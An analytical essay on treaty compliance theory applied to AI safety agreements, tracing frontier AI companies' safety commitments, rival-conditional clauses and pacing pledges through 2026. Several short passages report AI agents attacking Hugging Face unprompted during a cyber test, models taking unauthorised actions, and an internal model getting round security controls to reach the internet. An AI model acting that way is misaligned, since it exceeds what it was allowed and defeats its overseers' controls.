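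The CFC-11 case supports each side in part, because the government may have needed help while the companies needed enforcement. The Chinese government told the other parties that its monitoring of these chemicals was extremely weak, and it improved after spending money on detectors and training, as Chayes and Chayes would recommend. But the foam makers understood the ban and broke it because CFC-11 was cheaper, and the remedy included inspections and higher fines. Downs and colleagues could add that cheap substitutes had made this a fairly shallow obligation by 2018.

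The security cases give more support to Downs and colleagues, because misreading a treaty doesn't explain a secret weapons programme that employs tens of thousands of people. But enforcement has a poor record in these cases too. Sanctions did not make North Korea give up its weapons, and an earlier deal in 1994, which promised it fuel and reactors in return for freezing its programme, also broke down. Neither school has much to offer when a state values what the treaty forbids more than anything other states can give or take away.

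For AI, the two views seem to suit different commitments. If E skips a biological-weapons test because it has no qualified testers, A could lend it some, which would protect the public better than a fine. Vague wording in evaluation commitments also leaves room for honest disagreement, which a dispute procedure could settle. A training run at twice the cap is harder to excuse because it takes months of planning and a great many chips. The other parties should assume C meant to exceed the cap unless C has a convincing explanation.

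### Who must take part

One way negotiators can limit the damage from a future breach is to require a minimum level of participation before a treaty takes effect. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Countries could therefore join early without risking bearing the cost alone. An AI treaty might similarly take effect only after both the United States and China ratify it.

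Such a clause normally protects parties only at the start. Under Article 55 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty doesn't end merely because membership falls below the number it needed to take effect, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The five parties could, for example, agree that their cap lapses if the remaining members hold less than 80 percent of the group's computing power. The treaty would then survive if C, D or E left alone but lapse if A or B did, and all five would know this in advance.

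The economist Scott Barrett asked when threats of this kind hold a treaty together. No court can force states to stay in a treaty, so he called a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He sets out the basic argument, which uses only simple arithmetic, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003).

Suppose a party that holds back gives up 5 and provides a benefit of 2 to each of the five parties, including itself. Members hold back only if doing so makes them better off as a group.

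| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | None outside |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | −1 if they hold back, so they stop | 0 |

The treaty is stable only when it is so small that a single departure would destroy it. A member of the full treaty can raise its payoff from 5 to 8 by leaving, because the other four still gain from holding back. One of those four can then raise its payoff from 3 to 6 by leaving too. The remaining three each prefer to stay, because if one left, the other two would stop holding back and everyone would get nothing.

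If restraint costs 9 instead of 5, all five stay, because if one left, the other four would lose by continuing. But each gains only 1. Barrett concluded that treaties can attract nearly everyone when there isn't much to gain over acting alone, and tend to stay small when they could achieve a lot.

When the cost is 5, a clause ending the treaty as soon as anyone leaves wouldn't be believable, because the other four would each gain 3 by signing a new one. Rewards and penalties work better than such a clause if members are willing to carry them out. Barrett pointed to the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade in controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. In the example, if losing access to the members' chips lowered an outsider's payoff by 4, a country would get 4 by leaving the full treaty and 5 by staying, so all five would stay.

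Unlike the earlier example based on Schelling's model, this one assumes that an outsider benefits as much from the members' restraint as the members do. A state that fears its own unrestrained model has less reason to leave.

### Suspension and a way back

A treaty can also give its members responses between ignoring a breach and leaving. UNEP's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* contains three for the Montreal Protocol. The parties can offer the state in breach help, such as money, technology and training. They can also caution it or suspend some of its rights under the treaty, including rights to trade and to receive funds.

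An AI treaty could copy this if membership brings benefits that parties would not want to lose, such as chip deliveries or shared safety research. Suspending those benefits hurts C without releasing D from the cap. Suspending the cap would let D train a dangerous model of its own, which the parties could not later undo. Article 72 requires parties to a suspended treaty to avoid acts that would obstruct its resumption, but that will be hard to enforce once everyone has started racing.

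Under the Montreal Protocol, a party that doubts another's compliance starts by writing to the treaty's secretariat with supporting information. UNEP's *Non-compliance procedure (1998)* requires the secretariat to send a copy to the other party within two weeks. A party can also report itself. Israel did so in 2025, according to UNEP's *List of implementation committee recommendations*, after consuming 4.33 tonnes of a group of controlled chemicals, weighted by the harm they do to ozone. Its limit was 1.6 tonnes, and it said it was working on a plan to return to compliance. A developer that discovers it has miscounted its training compute would be more likely to admit it under a procedure like this than under one where any admission ends the agreement.

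Returning to compliance doesn't necessarily undo the harm. NOAA estimates that products in eastern China contained about 75,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in 2019 than before 2013, and the gas will keep leaking from them although the factories have stopped. A breach involving an AI model is harder to undo, because even if C deleted its oversized model in front of inspectors, the inspectors would have great difficulty proving that no copy existed elsewhere. It therefore makes sense to give C the best terms if it stops before training ends.

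One successful return to compliance should not reassure the parties for good, because a party's record may differ from one obligation to the next. The International Institute for Sustainable Development reports that countries have not reported 75 to 89 percent of their emissions of another gas, HFC-23, under the same treaty. Researchers attribute part of that gap to China as well. But *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the country's emissions of CFC-12, a close relative of CFC-11, have continued to fall.

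### How the limits end

A party is more likely to look for a way out if it can't see how the limits will ever end. Finke examined eight treaties or pairs of related treaties and found that none specified conditions under which its purpose would be achieved and the whole agreement would end. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave early. The lack of end conditions may be acceptable for biological weapons, which nobody expects to become safe. But the limits in most AI proposals are meant to end eventually, because a safe version of the technology could be very valuable.

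The simplest condition for ending the limits is a date. Everyone can verify it, but it has no connection with whether the danger has passed, and developers who expect the limits to expire can spend the last year preparing to race. Expert agreement that AI has become safe would be a better guide to the danger, but governments may disagree with the experts, and companies with billions at stake will try to influence them. Finke also considers waiting for a period without AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose, and a good record with weak models is little evidence that strong ones are safe.

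Finke's recommendation combines several of these. The limits would last five years, while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This would let states sign before hard scientific questions are settled. However, a party that wants to race could easily refuse every proposal and vote against the extension. Making the extension automatic unless most parties object would defeat that strategy, though some states might then refuse to join.

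Finke would allow a party to withdraw early because of extraordinary events, mainly in case a country outside the agreement becomes able to build frontier AI. If no such country existed, Finke would recommend having no withdrawal clause. A state that badly wants to leave could still break the treaty, but its exit would be a clear breach. With an "extraordinary events" clause, almost any government could leave and say that it had followed the rules.

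The parties also have to decide whether one party's lawful withdrawal ends the agreement for the others. North Korea's withdrawal left every other party bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of the great powers' fleets, notice from any one of the five parties would end the treaty for all of them. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and two years later the limits lapsed for Britain, the United States, France and Italy as well. Such a rule means the others aren't held back while a rival builds, and the notice period gives them time to prepare. But it also lets the least committed party decide how long the agreement lasts, and with AI, two years would be far too long for the others to wait.

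## What AI companies have done when rivals did not hold back

The law of treaties doesn't bind AI companies, so each decides for itself what to do when a rival falls short. If company D cuts its testing a month after company C does, D may be reacting to C, or both may be reacting to the same investors, customers or politicians. The order of events doesn't show which explanation is right. The evidence that D was reacting to C would be stronger if D named C as its reason when it had nothing to gain by blaming C, or if D changed its conduct in a way that only a reaction to C would explain. Little of what companies did between 2024 and 2026 meets either standard.

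### Promises to test models and publish the results

The first shortfall came before the Seoul commitments. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a late April 2024 Politico report that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to. Weeks later, sixteen companies accepted the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Companies that had seen the first promise go largely unkept were still willing to make a second one, perhaps because signing required little of them.

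The Seoul signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The following month, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. More than sixteen had signed by then, so several had breached the only part of the commitment with a firm date. The companies that had published kept their frameworks. They had little reason to drop them, since they lost no customers when other companies failed to publish.

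The dispute over Google is harder to classify. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model, a short "model card", about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the British institute, had examined the model.

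The Seoul text asks companies to be open about how they assess risks, but it sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model and lets them withhold sensitive information. Google could therefore argue that its report was not late under the text. But its critics were right about the purpose of the commitment, because a report published three weeks after a model's release can't help outsiders object beforehand.

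While Google's model card was still missing, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. The next day, 15 April, it published a new version of its safety framework that allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival did. The evidence that OpenAI was following Google's example is poor, although both moves came within three weeks of Google's lapse. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a report because it was not a frontier model. A company can hardly rewrite its whole safety framework in three weeks because a rival's model card is late. Both companies were also rushing to release models in the same crowded market, which is enough to explain late or missing paperwork.

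In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, published grades that a panel of experts had given to seven companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. The grades covered much more than the Seoul promises, so a poor grade doesn't prove that a company broke them. But the grades suggest that a company looking for an excuse to do less could have pointed to almost any of its rivals.

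### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some companies have said in advance that their safety measures may depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says that the company "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Under Google DeepMind's looser framework of February 2025, whether the company adopts the measures described may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

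Anthropic had a clause of this kind before either of them. In its safety policy, it warned from the start that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. In a later version, it reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk. That excuse works only if a rival has already made a catastrophe likely.

These clauses resemble the tables that students filled in for Fischbacher and colleagues' study, but they are too vague for anyone to calculate the companies' thresholds from them. However, OpenAI's wording suggests that one rival might be enough to meet its threshold.

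The condition that OpenAI stay ahead of the offender limits how far safeguards can fall. Suppose the five developers' safeguards score 9 out of 10 and C's drop to 4. If the other four all have OpenAI's clause, they might drop to 5, but they would have to stay above C. Google DeepMind's wording sets no such limit, so a developer could respond to C's 4 with a 3, which would entitle the next one to go lower still. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment also helps, because the other parties would learn that a rival had relaxed its safeguards and why. All of this depends on OpenAI judging its own case fairly, which Greenawalt thought people were bad at.

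### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In 2024, the company again committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

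On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second list on its own. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, but these now depend on its competitors. The promises concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

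| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it can |
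| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close race in which at least one competitor's safeguards are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

The last row describes a situation that the other three leave out, and it is probably the most likely one. If Anthropic were A in the group of five, C's poor safeguards would be enough to cancel A's promise to wait, even if B, D and E all had excellent ones. C could have the same effect without breaching anything if it kept its safety work secret, because the second promise requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor.

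Anthropic also took on new duties. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in certain cases, give it to outside reviewers who can publish their disagreements. It will publish a roadmap of safety goals, though it calls these goals "not hard commitments". About once a year, a third party will check whether the company followed its own procedures. Outsiders will therefore know more about what Anthropic is doing, but the company is bound by fewer promises that would force it to stop.

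The change was a revision, not a breach, because Anthropic's board can amend the policy and the company published the new text before reaching the levels at which the old pledge would have been hardest to keep. That does little to help a rival that had been relying on the pledge. By 8 July Anthropic had issued four more versions, according to the changelog in the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A rival can't predict much about what Anthropic will be committed to next year from a promise the company has rewritten five times in less than five months, even if every change was an improvement.

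### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's main justification for the revision is that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. But the company adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". By its own account, then, it made the revision in anticipation of what rivals might do, not in response to a rival's breach.

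In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons, and only part of one concerns other companies.

The first is that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing a quick test doesn't show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, partly because more powerful models existed by the time it ended. Even complete restraint by rivals would not have made these tests easier to interpret, though it might have left more time to run them.

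The second reason is political. Anthropic had hoped that dangerous capabilities would persuade governments to act, but found that policy in Washington had moved towards competitiveness and growth. The third is that no company may be able to meet the highest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, that described the strongest level of protection against model theft as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. OpenAI and Google could not have provided that help by keeping their own promises.

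Anthropic would probably have rewritten its policy even if every rival had behaved well, but it would have had less reason to make delay depend on what the others did. Rivals' expected conduct best explains that condition, while politics and the difficulty of the safeguards explain much of the rest of the revision.

Commercial pressure is harder to weigh because a company has obvious reasons not to mention it. Anthropic later told investors in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, as Tech Trenches notes. Someone at the company had probably thought of this in February. But customers don't always punish a company for refusing to do something profitable. Anthropic refused demands from the Pentagon around that time, and its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic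 Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, gave the critics' best answer. He told Axios, according to Atlas Daily, that AI companies had stalled regulation for years and so created the race that they now say leaves them no choice. If they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law, he said, the race might not have escalated. Anthropic can reply that it has asked for regulation more often than most. But Tegmark's argument still holds against the industry as a whole, because a company that helped defeat a rule binding everyone can't then treat its rivals' freedom as something it had no part in.

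In June Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the leading laboratories would all have to take part and show credibly that they had stopped. Anthropic loosely modelled the idea on the INF Treaty, an arms control agreement on intermediate-range missiles. Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one of the rivals would never stop. But a conditional offer can lead rivals to stop if they all make the same offer and can check on one another, which they couldn't do in June.

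Anthropic's revision probably did not lead others to loosen their policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written their own escape clauses about a year earlier, so they had little left to copy. It is also hard to show that Anthropic copied them, because it had reserved the right to follow a reckless rival before either of them did.

Good examples have perhaps spread more clearly than bad ones. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy, and that some companies later built filters similar to its own to block work on biological weapons. It counts this as the "race to the top" it had hoped for. The British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, so Anthropic's example was at most one cause. Still, companies would be unlikely to arrive separately at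 the same structure of if-then thresholds.

### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work in the summer of 2026, although no agreement required it. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, without being asked to. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic described its own pause on 31 August. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, gave its pretraining researchers safety work, and stopped developing new product features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work.

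Anthropic paused thirteen days after OpenAI's announcement, but its own models had taken unauthorised actions in tests for which the company had removed their usual cyber safeguards. Business Standard reports that OpenAI paused again in September, after an internal model got round security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. In each case, the company's own incidents explain the pause better than a rival's restraint does.

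Accidents at other companies do seem to have had some influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) named two developments that had convinced him the industry must slow down. One was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, and he urged every frontier company to behave as if it had happened to them. He had no obvious need to credit a competitor's misfortune, and this is among the clearest statements by a company leader that events at a rival made him more cautious.

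No other developer had promised to pause when OpenAI or Anthropic did, so neither the developers that carried on nor the two companies that later resumed work broke a commitment. Axios observed that both companies were slowing some training and some releases but "neither is stopping". In remarks to Fortune (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a group that works on AI standards, welcomed the changes but asked for pacing that is predictable and verifiable instead of ad hoc. It is hard to build an agreement on ad hoc pauses, because a rival that wants to join doesn't know when they will start, what they will cover or how long they will last.

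### An offer that OpenAI matched

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-level access, so they could report incidents and check whether the company followed its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this alone. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made cooperation difficult. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance could be verified. Amodei said that pacing didn't mean halting training.

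OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that he agreed and that OpenAI would adopt the evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The evidence that one company's conduct caused another's is unusually good here, because Altman answered a specific proposal within days, said he was answering it, and promised the same unusual measure. But he also said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, so the company may already have been close to a similar decision.

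The first step was also the easiest to match, because giving an evaluator a desk and a staff pass doesn't delay a training run. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, endorsed the call to pace the frontier. He thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. There was wide agreement on the principle, but much less on anything that would make a company fall behind its rivals.

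Even the easier promise, to give evaluators "employee-like" access, proved awkward to keep. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls it an excellent commitment but writes that the laboratories have withheld the full access of employees to protect their trade secrets. Whether this is a breach depends on what "employee-like" means, since plenty of employees can't see everything either. METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn under this arrangement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. If so, the rivals who need reassurance could not see evidence that METR saw.

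Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to the proposal coming from Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it asked everyone to slow down. A leader who proposes a slowdown may be sincere and may also be protecting its lead. Rivals can't judge its motives from the proposal alone. They can learn more from whether the leader gives something up first, so a sincere leader has a good reason to do so.

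### Meta, Washington and Beijing

Meta declined the invitation. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that laboratories could police themselves without needing anyone's permission or a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker. He also pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta broke no promise, because it never joined. Refusing to join isn't necessarily reckless, since a company can reject a shared rule and still sometimes do what the rule would require.

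President Trump answered Amodei's proposal with "whoever wins AI, wins". Chinese state media called it an attempt to hold China back, which wasn't unreasonable, since Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insisted no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. The two governments rejected the plan before any company had slowed down enough to test it, so their refusal can't have been a response to cheating.

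Yet Meta signed the White House accord at the end of September, two weeks after Zuckerberg's objection, along with the companies that had welcomed Amodei's plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Meta may have accepted the accord because it doesn't limit the pace of development. The other likely reason is that the request came from the president, whom a company can't refuse as easily as a competitor.

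The signatories set the accord's first firm deadline only in December, so there has hardly been time for anyone to breach it. But its short history suggests that a government can sometimes get a company to join when its rivals' example couldn't. This makes it harder to claim that the companies followed one another, because all of them were dealing with the same White House.

### Whether rivals used the time to gain ground

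Earlier in the year, Anthropic had already held back its Mythos model from February to June because the model could find and exploit flaws in software. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He had an interest in making the sacrifice sound large, but the claim is plausible, because a company that holds back loses some of its lead even if competitors only carry on as before.

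The same distinction applies to the autumn's releases. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claimed that the last of them led an index of coding agents. Chinese companies kept publishing models too, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out on 4 November and scored 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Freedom Bunker, which collected these examples, presents them as proof that others won't slow down.

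Google's and Moonshot's releases prove that others didn't slow down. Showing that either company took advantage of the pauses would require evidence that it moved faster than it otherwise would have. Chinese laboratories had been releasing flagship models nearly every month all year. Frontier models also take months to build, so Google must have made most of the important decisions about its October models before OpenAI's September pause began. OpenAI says that this pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but it could have lost ground even if no rival changed its plans.

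The companies that called for pacing also kept competing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. In November Anthropic released two more models, restricting the more powerful one to vetted organisations. "We called for pacing, not pausing," its head of product management for research told CNBC. She was right that Anthropic had promised only pacing. But a competitor using Anthropic's conduct to judge how much to hold back would have seen it releasing models about as fast as before.

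METR similarly found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports. Freedom Bunker says the comparison covers March 2024 to October 2025 and that AI's own research work accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the gain. The baseline differs from the one in Anthropic's policy, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they are close enough to suggest that the promises about "highly capable" models may soon apply, if they don't already.

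### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Anthropic announced the most specific restraint so far. Besides delaying pretraining, it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using that model to make future models more capable. Safety research was exempt. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay to pretraining, which sets it apart from the summer's pauses.

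He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports. If the lead is three months, six weeks is half of it. Lifland estimates that such a delay sets back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, but he is measuring AI progress rather than a company's competitive position. A company can lose much of its commercial position while AI capabilities change little, which is a poor exchange for the public. This is especially likely if smaller research continues in the meantime, and Amodei acknowledges that it has, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

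In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) is harsher about the 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks he should have said 85 instead of 50. He supposes that once AI starts improving itself, it might need six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days come to 12 weeks, which gives people some time to notice trouble but not much to understand six successive systems.

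Even so, the February policy didn't require any of this. Given Amodei's remark about how close the leading companies are, Anthropic probably didn't have the clear lead under which it had promised to wait, and there was no strong evidence that every rival had contained the risks. Anthropic held back a little on its own, though it had written that it couldn't commit to doing so. So the clauses that depend on rivals are an imperfect guide to conduct. They set out what a company reserves the right to do, but its leaders may be more or less patient than that.

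Profit may have helped. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in its share sale eleven days earlier, and its share price rose by about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise can't show that investors liked the delay, though they evidently didn't panic about it. Democratic victories in the midterm elections had also made a safety law more likely, and a company that expects a law may adopt a mild version early to influence what the law requires.

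OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. It called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and for proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each new threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It did not offer to match the 14 days. OpenAI could not have written the proposal from scratch in a few hours, so the timing is only weak evidence that Anthropic's announcement caused it.

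OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards. It proposed basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and said it would publish its own progress on this measure even though the figures are commercially sensitive. If the other laboratories did the same, each would know roughly how fast the rest were moving. The offer addresses the same uncertainty that Anthropic treats in its policy as a reason not to promise a delay.

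Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. He describes this as an experiment that the company may lengthen, and there are practical reasons to start with a short wait. But the difference of 46 to 76 days is probably the best available measure of how much more restraint Anthropic thinks is right but won't undertake until its rivals have to do the same.
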